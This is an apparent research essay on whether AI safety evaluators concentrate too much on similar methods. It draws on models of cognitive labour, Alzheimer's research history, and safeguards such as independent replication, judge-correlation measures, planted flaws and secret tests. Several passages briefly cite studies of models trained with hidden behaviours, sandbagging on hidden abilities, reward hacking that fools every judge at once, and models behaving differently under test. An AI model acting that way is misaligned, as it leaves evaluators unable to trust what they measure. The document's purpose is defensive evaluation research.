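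In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found more common ground when they compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, many of which they collected from the websites of labs and institutes. They sorted the risks in the safety papers into 56 categories and those in the ethics papers into 60. Both groups' concerns included opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The safety papers also became more like the ethics papers over time, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may have made everyone's prose more alike.

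### Do safety researchers think alike?

Safety researchers have for years disputed that their field is uniform. Many accept only parts of the early arguments of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a superintelligent AI could escape human control. Some started working on safety before reading those arguments and brought different methods.

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more disagreement than expected. Seven thought the first human-level AI would resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, or about people gradually losing influence over their own institutions.

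McLean chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, so the interviews probably overstate how much a typical group of safety researchers would disagree. They also understate it in one way, because everyone interviewed took the idea of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available. Some of the experts criticised the field as insular or lacking independent thought.

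Despite their disagreements, the experts were most enthusiastic about the same few kinds of work: interpretability, tests of a model's behaviour, and research on governance. People can favour the same project for different reasons. Someone who fears a takeover might study a model's internals to look for hidden goals, while someone who fears inequality might study them to find out why the model turns down certain loan applicants. Agreement on topics is therefore weak evidence that researchers share assumptions.

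Researchers on different topics can also share an assumption without noticing. One might study a model's internal workings while another attacks it with hostile prompts, and both might assume that the danger lies in a single model they can examine by itself. Only 19 of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count were mainly about groups of interacting AI systems. If the worst failures come from such groups, spreading researchers more evenly across the other 18 topics would do little to reveal them.

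## When a field gains from spreading its effort

A field can have good reasons to concentrate on a few topics. If one approach is much more promising than the rest, researchers who try something else may waste years. Philosophers of science have built models of when a field should concentrate its researchers and when it should spread them across approaches. None of these models describes AI safety evaluation, so their lessons for the field depend on which of the models' conditions it meets.

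### Ten researchers and two approaches

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They could study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all agreed that the X-ray method gave any one chemist a better chance, so they all used it. Each chemist's choice was sensible, but together their choices left no one building models, and they never found the structure because only model-building could reveal it.

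The case for spreading researchers across approaches rests on diminishing returns. Suppose ten researchers can each work on approach A or approach B. With n researchers, A succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ) and B with probability 0.4(1 − 0.5ⁿ). Each extra researcher halves the gap between an approach's chance of success and its maximum, which is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. The tenth researcher on A therefore adds less than 0.001 to its chance of success, while the first on B adds 0.2.

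If all ten work on A, they succeed with probability 0.80. If six work on A and four on B, the probability of success is about 0.79 for A and 0.375 for B. If the two approaches fail independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.87, the highest for any split.

The gain shrinks if both approaches rest on the same doubtful assumption. Suppose that neither can work unless the assumption is true, and that it has a 90% chance of being true, but that each approach is as likely to succeed overall as before. The 6–4 split now succeeds with probability

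0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.7875/0.9)(1 − 0.375/0.9)],

or about 0.83, so roughly half the gain has gone. If the assumption has only an 80% chance of being true, splitting up is slightly worse than putting everyone on A. With ten researchers, A then fails almost only when the assumption is false, and B fails in those cases too.

| Researchers on A and B | No shared assumption | Shared assumption, 90% likely | Shared assumption, 80% likely |
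|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Kitcher simplified the mathematics by assuming that the two approaches could not both succeed. If their ceilings are p₁ and p₂, there are N researchers, and k measures how quickly an approach responds to extra people, the best number to put on the better approach is

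n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/2k.

With ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 and returns that diminish as fast as in the example, the formula assigns only 5.5 of the ten researchers to the better approach, even though it is twice as promising as the other. But if each extra researcher closed only about 5% of the remaining gap to the ceiling, all ten should work on the better approach. Concentration therefore makes sense when the field is small, progress on each approach is slow, or one approach is far better.

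Concentrating effort also makes sense when an approach achieves little until a critical mass of people work on it. Kitcher found that everyone in a field should work on the better approach if even their combined effort would not bring it to its full potential.

Urgency can favour concentration too. Kitcher considered two incompatible theories, one of which must be true. If everyone pursues the same theory, the field gains a value u₁ if that theory is true and loses the same amount if it is false. If the field divides and settles the question, it gains a smaller value u₂. Dividing is better when

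p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁,

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, and p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems when enough people work on it. Suppose p is 0.6 and u₂ is half of u₁. The field should divide if the leading theory is 60% likely to be true, but not if it is 70% likely. A field that badly needs an answer now has a high u₁ relative to u₂, and so more reason to back the favourite.

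Scientists may divide themselves between approaches without being told to. If whoever finds the answer wins a prize, some will choose the less promising approach because they would have fewer rivals. Kitcher calculated that about two-thirds of the researchers in the example would choose A, and that a 7–3 split does almost as well as the best split. This can fail when an approach needs a critical mass of researchers, because one person who switches alone achieves nothing. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who could move a whole team at once.

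### When bad luck spreads

In Kitcher's model, researchers know each approach's prospects. In practice, they have to learn them from results, and *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) found that sharing those results widely can make a community less reliable.

In a hypothetical example, ten doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that might be slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor treats 1,000 patients with whichever drug seems better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. The new drug actually works 50.1% of the time, so about 46% of the batches of 1,000 patients who receive it will have fewer than 500 successes, making it look worse than the old one.

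If all the doctors see each other's results, a few unlucky batches can persuade everyone to drop the new drug, and nobody then collects the evidence that would show the mistake. If the doctors sit in a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, the group learns more slowly but more reliably, because bad results take longer to spread and someone is more likely to keep using the new drug until better results arrive.

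Research on stomach ulcers went wrong in a similar way. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but the stain used in the study shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers then gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and few took it seriously again until the late 1970s. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that the idea was right.

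*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings and found that sharing less helped only on a small range of hard problems. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%, where only about 5% of batches would be misleading. The advantage was larger when researchers collected less data in each round, and smaller in bigger communities.

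Sharing less can also be very slow. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original tiny difference between the options, the ring always found the better option, while the fully connected network found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected network.

Rosenstock and colleagues think it odd to withhold data when good data is scarce. They suggest instead that some researchers keep testing an option that looks inferior, or that the field demand more evidence before abandoning one. In a related model, researchers who tried the apparently worse option 35% of the time did better when everyone shared results, while those who tried it only 5% of the time did better in a ring, where each researcher shared results only with two neighbors.

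Other work supports the idea that a field needs to keep its variety long enough to avoid settling on a poor option. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many methods of improving group decisions work by prolonging this variety. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the same methods can stop a field from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that variety helps only when problems are hard enough, which is close to what Rosenstock and colleagues concluded from a different kind of model.

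*Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) also provides some evidence from real science. It examined published claims about how drugs affect genes. When a few scientists had collaborated on several of the papers behind a claim, the papers were more likely to use the same methods and cite the same literature, and the claim was much less likely to replicate. This is a correlation. It also concerns shared methods as much as shared results, so it is better evidence against working in the same way than against exchanging data.

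### What happens when everyone gets the same advice

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates scientists who take advice from an AI tool. The simulation shows when uniform advice helps a community search for good methods, though it applies to shared guidance for safety evaluators only by analogy.

They used an NK landscape, a standard way to represent problems whose parts affect each other. A research strategy consists of N yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a particular animal model or piece of software. K is the number of other choices that affect how well each one works. If K is zero, a researcher can improve each choice separately. As K grows, researchers can get stuck. Suppose a strategy scores 0.6, and changing either of two choices alone lowers the score to 0.4, but changing both raises it to 0.9. A researcher who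 changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 0.6. The "landscape" is the full set of strategies and their scores, and 0.6 is a low peak in it with a higher one nearby.

In the main simulations, 100 researchers faced 20 choices, which allowed more than a million strategies. The AI tool could advise on ten of the choices. In each round, a researcher might copy a more successful colleague, try changing one choice within their own expertise, or ask the tool. Under uniform advice, the tool recommended the current top performer's settings for those ten choices. Researchers accepted advice only if it improved their own score, but asking used up the round either way.

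Uniform advice reduced the variety of strategies by 25% on average. Whether this did harm depended mainly on how separate the ten choices the tool covered were from the ten it didn't. Fazelpour and colleagues measured this separation by the share of dependencies that stayed within each half. When the share was at least 0.8, low or moderate use of the tool improved the community's final results. At 0.7 or below, the tool helped very little at best, and heavy use made results worse.

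Outside the favourable conditions, advice that suited the leading researcher often didn't suit someone whose other choices were different, so asking for it wasted time that could have gone into exploring. When the advice did help, everyone could adopt it too early and settle on a strategy that was good but not the best. Communities whose members could each explore only five choices kept small gains, because the tool filled gaps in their expertise. Those whose members could explore 15 often gained at first but ended up worse off than without the tool.

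Fazelpour and colleagues then tested two alternatives to uniform advice. Randomised advice was to use the settings of a researcher picked at random from the top 10%. Personalised advice was to make the single change, among the ten choices, that would most improve the asking researcher's strategy.

| Advice | If the problem splits cleanly | If the parts interact | Variety of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
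| Uniform | Helps with low or moderate use | Little help, and harmful with heavy use | Falls |
| Randomised | Helps, even with heavier use | Little help or harmful | Falls |
| Personalised | Helps, though slightly less than randomised advice if the split is complete | Helps substantially | Holds steady or rises slightly with light use |

Randomising gave researchers different advice, but that advice could still be wrong for them. An extra test suggests that fit matters most. In that test, the tool still copied all ten settings from a colleague, but it chose the colleague whose settings best suited the person asking. The community did substantially better than with uniform advice.

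The advantage of personalised advice is partly built into the model, because the tool has a complete record of each researcher's choices and predicts exactly what each change would do. Results were only slightly worse when the tool sometimes made mistakes, but real advisers would also have to discover undocumented details of people's work. The model also makes uniform advice look better than it might be in practice, because its researchers spot and reject bad advice at once, while real researchers might follow it for years.

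For safety evaluators, a standard prompt resembles uniform advice, while a standard procedure for finding the best prompt for each AI system is closer to personalised advice. The Network recommends the procedure, which would be the better choice under this model if prompts interact with the rest of the test.

### Did Alzheimer's research bet too much on one idea?

Critics say Alzheimer's researchers have concentrated too much on the amyloid cascade hypothesis. It holds that a protein called amyloid-beta forms sticky plaques between brain cells and starts a chain of events that destroys the cells. Scott Small, who directs an Alzheimer's research centre, called the hypothesis "seductively compelling" (Quanta Magazine, 2022).

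The science journalist Sharon Begley made the strongest accusation in 2019. She wrote, in a passage quoted by The Free Press, that influential researchers had "systematically thwarted alternative approaches" through their hold on the field. More than two dozen scientists with other ideas said that believers in amyloid had influenced which studies leading journals published and who got funding and tenure. Scientific American's *It's Time to Shift Tactics on Alzheimer's Disease* adds Begley's caveat that the amyloid camp was "neither organized nor nefarious". The dissenting scientists had reason to resent the dominant view, and reviewers may have rejected some of their ideas on merit. Still, more than a dozen amyloid drugs had failed by the time the Scientific American article appeared.

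Researchers also had good reasons to back amyloid. In *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*, Yassine (2026) points out that mutations behind inherited Alzheimer's strongly implicated the protein, that it was an attractive drug target, and that brain scans eventually let researchers measure whether a drug was removing it. Yassine is still struck by how much of the drug industry chose the same strategy, and wonders whether researchers moved too quickly from the rare inherited disease to the common late-life form.

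The best reply to the critics is that the work eventually produced drugs. Regulators approved lecanemab and donanemab, which clear amyloid from the brain and slowed decline in their main trials (康, *抗阿茲海默症藥物療效定義引論戰 醫療界籲以病患為中心*, 2026). This year's World Alzheimer Report no longer describes the disease as universally untreatable, though it calls the new drugs' benefit modest (Cassella, *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes. Here's Why*, 2026). Lecanemab's effect may last for five years (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, *Wirkung und Sicherheit von Lecanemab können über fünf Jahre erhalten bleiben*, 2026).

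How much patients gain from amyloid antibodies is in dispute. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled 17 trials of these drugs, with 20,342 participants in total. It judged their effects on thinking and on the severity of dementia "trivial" after 18 months, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Cochrane Review*. Critics object to the review's methods. 康 quotes the neuroscientist Adrian Owen, who thinks the deeper problem is that the field has never agreed on how large an effect must be to matter to patients.

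The approvals show that amyloid research wasn't a dead end, but they don't show that the field divided its effort well. In Kitcher's terms, amyloid could have been the most promising single approach and still have received too much of the money. If ten researchers all work on approach A, they will succeed 80% of the time, but their success wouldn't prove that they were right to all choose the same approach.

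Critics would have a stronger case if a neglected approach now did better. Drug developers are turning to another protein, tau, although Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *The next frontier for Alzheimer's drugs*, note that it is uncertain whether tau drugs are effective or safe. If they work well, more money for tau decades ago would plausibly have helped patients sooner. Even then, nobody could test that claim directly, and researchers may have needed recent advances to make such drugs.

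### Which conditions hold for safety evaluation?

Returns to some kinds of evaluation seem to be diminishing, since most agent-safety benchmarks are so alike in design. That favours moving some people to other approaches. But a small institute may not have enough staff to pursue several approaches well, and Kitcher's critical-mass case suggests that it should pick one. The Network's members could still achieve variety by specialising in different methods.

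Researchers would gain much less from spreading their effort across several methods if those methods shared a doubtful assumption. For example, ten kinds of behavioural test could all depend on models behaving the same way under test as in ordinary use. If the best test might fail mainly because that assumption is false, adding the other nine is like splitting researchers in the last column of the table. A method that could detect dangers when the assumption is false would be worth more, even if it were less reliable overall.

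Zollman's conditions hold only partly. There are few evaluators, and signs of a rare danger may be weak, which makes misleading early results more likely. But evaluators can run an old test and a new one on the same model in the same week, so they don't have to abandon one to try the other. They also often have to report before a model's release, and slowing communication as a remedy could delay results they need. The theoretical models therefore give evaluators little reason to withhold results from each other, and more reason to keep trying methods that did badly at first.

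Uniform advice looks safest for parts of an evaluation that work independently of the rest, such as storing logs or reporting uncertainty. It looks riskier for prompts, tools and settings such as temperature, which affected the two models differently in the Network's joint hacking tests.

Common methods make results easier to compare and understand, a large benefit of concentration that the models leave out. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes how researchers in computer vision and language processing found each other's papers easier to read once both fields used the same type of neural network. But the paper also argues that the success of unified theories in physics doesn't justify unified methods in machine learning. Physicists can expect a common theory to work because all matter consists of the same particles. Safety evaluators have no comparable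 reason to expect one method to detect both a model's knowledge of biological weapons and its willingness to deceive its developers.

Safety evaluation most clearly fails to meet the condition that researchers can recognise success. Kitcher's chemists know a correct answer when they find one, Zollman's doctors see which patients recover, and the researchers on the NK landscape learn their scores immediately. Evaluators know they have succeeded when they demonstrate a dangerous ability, but when they find nothing, they can't tell whether the model is safe or the method is poor. They may therefore lack the evidence to drop the weaker methods and agree on the best one.

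## How to guard against a common failure

Evaluators can reduce the risk that they all fail together while still sharing software and guidance. Some safeguards, such as comparing scores before comparing code, take almost no effort, while others take a lot of expert time or make results harder for outsiders to check. Few people have tried any of them in AI safety evaluation, so much of the evidence comes from other fields, including software, medicine and research funding.

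### Work apart, then compare

Two teams can protect themselves against a shared bug by building the same test separately. They agree on a written question, such as how many of a set of hacking challenges a model can solve in ten attempts. Each team writes its own prompts, scaffold and scoring code, runs the test and records a score. The teams exchange code and logs only after both have recorded their scores, and then look for the cause of any difference between the scores.

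Evaluators' independence depends on whether they compare scores before sharing code. If the institutes in the Network's 2024 pilot had shared their code first, all three might have copied the same fault. Order also matters when people check an AI's work. Ghanem argues that reviewers who read the AI's verdict before forming their own are no longer independent of it, and cites research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to commit to an answer first.

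Building a test twice costs nearly twice as much as building it once. AI coding agents could write the second version cheaply, but Ron and colleagues found that programs by different AI models often shared a mistake. Writing more versions also can't expose an error in the written question they all start from. If a real attacker would make thousands of attempts and the question allows ten, both teams will underestimate the danger and their results will agree. Someone outside both teams should review the question before the teams start.

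### Check serious findings another way

If a result could determine whether a company releases a model, evaluators should check it with a different method, not just a second version of the same test. Ghanem recommends tools that don't rely on a language model's judgement wherever they exist. For example, a program can check directly whether an agent deleted a file. Such tools catch only the kinds of fault their developers wrote them to catch.

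A simple tool can find things that an AI overlooks. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers reversed the effect of one variable in each of eight medical prediction models, such as the effect of age on the risk of death. A script found all eight reversals. An AI auditor that could only query the models found seven in all three of its runs and missed the eighth every time, so running it again would probably not have helped. The reversal it missed changed the affected patients' predictions less than any of the others did.

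A method can also be worth adding even if it does worse on average. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI investigator could identify hidden behaviours that the researchers had trained into 56 models. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with a model, and in 30.9% when it could also read transcripts from Anthropic's Petri. But it spotted models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 attempts with the transcripts, and in 17 of 64 without them. An evaluator who kept only the method with the better average would have missed that behaviour about three-quarters of the time.

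Evaluators can't assume that a different technology will make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two specialised decision models, which grade work faster and more cheaply than general-purpose language models. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper suggests several possible causes, including unwritten grading conventions and similar training, but its data can't show which were responsible.

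### Choose judges by their mistakes

Three judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.1 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.1), or 2.5, independent votes under the effective-number formula. Kohli got only 2.18 from nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391.

Such judges may be hard to find. The correlations between pairs of Kohli's judges ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, so no pair was as independent as this example requires. Three judges with a correlation of 0.161 between each pair would be worth 2.27 votes, still slightly more than all nine judges together. To reach a correlation of 0.1, an evaluator would probably need to include a human expert on the panel.

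Using judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. When Kohli picked the best judge from each of seven model families, the panel counted as only 1.93 independent votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard questions. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found more benefit from mixing families. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. Even so, its 21 judge configurations counted as about 2.6 independent votes.

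Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a better way to choose a panel of judges. They gave 32 models questions that many people had already answered, then scored every possible panel of five or seven models. In all eight comparisons, some panels were both more accurate and more varied than the panel of the most accurate individual judges. Replacing at most two of those top judges raised their measure of variety by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The removed judges ranked in the top six for accuracy, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. The panel could spare one or two strong judges because the strong judges made so many of the same mistakes.

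| Panel | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| 32 judges on three language tasks | 0.43–0.49 | 2.0–2.2 |
| 21 judge configurations for product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 9 judges from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 7 judges, the best from each family | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| 3 hypothetical judges | 0.10 | 2.5 |

Luck may explain part of the accuracy gains, because the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same questions. A gain of 0.1 points on 1,000 questions is only one more correct answer. More variety also isn't always good, since adding judges who are wrong in unusual ways makes a panel more varied. On one task, the more varied panels were only slightly more likely to match the spread of human opinion.

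Correlations between pairs of judges can also miss the most important failure, which is every judge being wrong at once. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that these correlations can't reveal how often this happens. Suppose a model gives four equally common kinds of answer. One kind fools all three judges, and each of the others fools a different judge. Each judge is then wrong half the time, and any two are wrong together a quarter of the time, just as independent judges would be. The correlation between any two is therefore zero, and the formula gives three effective votes. But all three are wrong together on a quarter of the answers, twice as often as independent judges would be. Evaluators should therefore count how often all the judges are wrong together, using answers from the kind of model they plan to test.

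Evaluators should also run each judge twice before comparing it with others. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which borrows methods from wargaming, found that when judges could rule freely, rerunning the same judge changed nearly as many outcomes as switching to a judge from another developer. Evaluators who skip this step could mistake random variation for independence between judges.

Kohli suggests treating results with caution when a panel has fewer than half as many effective votes as judges. This rule is too lenient for small panels. With a correlation of 0.391, three judges provide 1.68 effective votes and pass, while nine provide 2.18 and fail. A minimum number of effective votes for panels of any size would be better.

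### Plant flaws to test the evaluators

Evaluators can't count the dangers they have all missed unless someone plants flaws for them to find. An organiser builds known flaws into models, tasks or reports, and the evaluators search without knowing what the flaws are or where to look.

Suppose an organiser plants 100 flaws, and one evaluator misses 20 of them while another misses 30. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about six of the same flaws. If they both miss the same 18, they fail together three times as often as independence predicts. Ghanem proposes a similar ratio for AI systems that write and check software, and argues for measuring it again whenever a model changes.

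Planted flaws can lead to quick improvements. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes planting defects to test a set of automatic software checks. In four categories, the checks accepted 14 of 17 defects they should have rejected. After repairs, they accepted none. The exercise found real weaknesses, but it doesn't show how the checks would handle defects their developers hadn't seen. The method can also work on a larger scale. Ghanem recounts that in a 2025 DARPA competition, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws, along with 18 real ones that nobody had known about.

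In tests of AI behaviour, the results depend heavily on how the flaw was planted. The best tool in AuditBench raised the investigator's success rate to 58%. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. A detection rate therefore depends as much on the planted flaws as on the evaluator. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which a single team searched ten models for hidden abilities, warns that an exercise of this size can't provide quantitative guarantees. An evaluator who finds ten out of ten planted flaws could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Finding thirty out of thirty would lower that limit to about 10%.

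Carelessness can invalidate a test that uses planted flaws. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), an automatic checker at first found every planted flaw because the researchers had inserted the phrases it searched for. They then planted flaws by deleting evidence or rewriting sections without those phrases. *CrossAudit* (2026) planted 43 defects in a trial meant to be blind, but accidentally exposed the answer key. Anyone could also have reconstructed the key from the project's public code. To avoid this, the organiser should be independent of the evaluators, keep the key off shared systems and fix the scoring rules in advance.

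Planting flaws takes skilled staff and, for some tests, the computing power to train special models. It is also limited to the flaws people think of.

### Keep some tests secret

Developers can't train on questions they have never seen. NIST launched a blind-test programme based on this idea in July 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), people with unpublished data give NIST a dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment and publishes the scores, with their uncertainty, on a public leaderboard.

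The programme started with results from one model on three tests, which cover quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tasks and datasets over four phases. None of the first three is a safety test, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns people not to expect similar performance on new tasks. The programme therefore shows how a government could run blind safety tests, but not yet how well they would work. A safety version would also need to limit how often a developer could enter, so that nobody could submit many versions of a model and release the one that scored best by chance.

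When evaluators send secret questions through a company's API, the questions reach the company's servers, where staff could in principle record them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements do too little to protect evaluators' secrets. Running the model at an outside laboratory solves this problem, but a company may refuse to hand over its most valuable model. Evaluators should then assume that a question stays secret only until they first use it.

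Evaluators can rotate their tests, using part of a large pool each time and retiring questions after use. This is expensive because it requires many new questions. An institute that tested ten models a year with 100 fresh questions each would need 1,000 a year, while Scale's whole DualChem benchmark has 600. Repeating a few old questions in each round would let evaluators compare scores across years, but those questions would be the most likely to leak.

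A cheaper option is to publish some questions and hold back the rest. If a model does much better on the public questions, it has probably trained on them or on something similar. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper from ISED, the Canadian ministry that houses the country's AI safety institute, recommends this check and says the members of the Network are well suited to run it. It advises withholding a large proportion of the questions, because developers can use the published ones to generate many more like them.

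The hidden set also has to be large enough to show a difference. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its true rate could plausibly be between 74% and 89%, so a five-point gap between two sets of that size could easily be due to chance. Each set would need about 430 questions to distinguish such a gap from chance.

Keeping tests secret doesn't stop a model from recognising their style, so evaluators also need to vary the settings, ideally by basing some on real use.

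Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. OpenAI found serious faults in dozens of SWE-bench Verified problems by having engineers read them, which outsiders can't do with a hidden test. ISED proposes telling the public how an evaluator built and checked a dataset, while letting trusted bodies such as other institutes see sensitive details. Evaluators could go further by having at least one outside institute read every secret test, and by publishing harmless questions once they retire them.

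### Standardise the report, leave the method open

The AI Security Institute notes that the Network's members have not agreed on how flexible a report template should be. A strict template makes reports easy to compare and omissions obvious. But if it has a box for a benchmark score and no room for a study of a model's internal workings, evaluators have less reason to do that study. ISED argues that templates should stay flexible and warns that rigid standards could encourage gaming or hold back innovation.

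The Network could settle much of this by standardising what evaluators report while letting them use any method. ISED's minimum would be a good start. It covers the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. Evaluators can supply all of these whether they attack a model with hostile prompts or study its internal workings.

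NIST is trying something similar for AI systems in general. Its draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out four stages for designing an assessment and lets each organisation choose its own tests. NIST accepted comments until 6 October 2026, so it is too early to know whether organisations will choose their own tests or copy the framework's worked example.

A common format for transcripts would also make tools and judges easier to replace. Evaluators could mark old transcripts with a new judge, or move their records to new software without converting them. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that standardised evaluations would make it cheaper for companies to operate across borders. Common reports might save companies some of that money even without common tests, because a company could send the same documents to several governments.

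Regulators who require a particular test should give it an expiry date. The test would lapse unless someone showed that it still worked, so critics would not have to prove that it had failed. SWE-bench Verified lasted only 18 months, which suggests reviewing tests of fast-improving skills about once a year. Reviews take time, and officials may renew a test out of habit unless each renewal requires new evidence, such as results on newly planted flaws. The old test should stay in use until a replacement is ready, so that its expiry doesn't leave a gap in testing.

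Regulators should also accept other methods that work at least as well as the existing one. To judge this, they should test both methods on the same planted flaws and compare how many each finds. If they instead required a new test to produce the same scores as the old one, it would have to repeat the old one's mistakes, and a more accurate test could be rejected.

### Pay for unpopular approaches

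Having several funders helps only if they choose projects separately. The UK institute's Alignment Project, for example, combined many funders with a single selection process. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Coefficient Giving had put around $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before the project began.

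The project attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries, as UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, which works out at about £450,000 each. The winners came from fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science:

- Economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems, and what happens when a system deliberately forgets things.
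- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are developing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.
- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

The Alignment Project therefore brought new methods into the field, although Bengio was already one of the field's most influential figures. It did less to widen the choice of problems. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the programme to research on preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions, or on designing systems that don't attempt them. The programme's 16 funders include governments, charities and AI companies, but an applicant rejected by the panel could not then seek funding from any of them through the programme. UK AISI had planned to open another round in summer 2026, but its web page *The Alignment Project*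 now says that a similar programme is unlikely this year, though UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

New funders can also choose familiar topics. The AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 projects after inviting proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. These grants may well be useful, but two of the four topics were already central to safety evaluation.

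Some funders outside AI safety have tried partial lotteries, in which experts reject weak proposals and a random draw decides among the rest. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, introduced one for its small grants in 2022. Its *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) suggested that the winners could become more diverse in ethnicity and institution. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reported that by January 2025, many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, and rejected applicants were more willing to accept the outcome.

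The lottery was also meant to save assessors and applicants time. The British Academy has since extended it to a scheme for early-career researchers and is working with independent academics to analyse the results. SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age* (2026) reports that the small grants programme now funds 27% of the roughly 900 applications in each round, and that applicants come from many more institutions.

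These findings are about who applies and who wins, and they don't show that the lottery funded more unusual ideas or produced better research. Stafford (2025) lists innovation, conservatism and project quality among the outcomes that experiments on lotteries should measure. The academy's grants are also worth only about £10,000, so a lottery might work differently for a safety project that needs a team and a lot of computing power.

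A lottery's effect depends on when it happens in the selection process. If the Alignment Project had drawn its 60 winners at random from the 101 shortlisted proposals, each would have had a 59% chance. But most of the rejected proposals never reached the shortlist, so a lottery at that stage would not have helped them. To help unpopular ideas, a funder would need to use a looser standard for entry to the lottery, based on whether a project is competent and safe rather than whether reviewers find it promising.

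A funder could also reserve part of the budget, perhaps a tenth, for projects that divide the reviewers. One reviewer's strong support would be enough to fund a competent proposal, even if the others disliked it. More of these projects would probably fail, so the funder should judge them partly by whether they tested something nobody else was testing. There is little evidence on how well this would work in AI safety, but a trial seems affordable. A tenth of the Alignment Project's money would have paid for about six average grants.

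### Objections, and rules to meet them

With many different evaluators, developers may choose the most lenient. The problem can arise even when no evaluator is biased. Suppose their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of four points. A company that sees three scores and publishes only the highest gains about 3.4 points on average. With five evaluators, it gains about 4.7. The variety that protects against common errors therefore also gives a company more chances to find a flattering result.

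*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists races to the bottom among the problems with the current system and proposes an international consortium that would accredit evaluators and assign work to them. A national regulator could apply the same idea by drawing an evaluator at random from an approved list. Companies would pay into a common fund instead of paying the evaluator directly, and the evaluator would publish its main findings whatever they were. The choice should be random because a regulator that always picked its favourite evaluator would bring back the monoculture. In countries where no regulator has this power, a company could promise in advance to accept the result of a draw.

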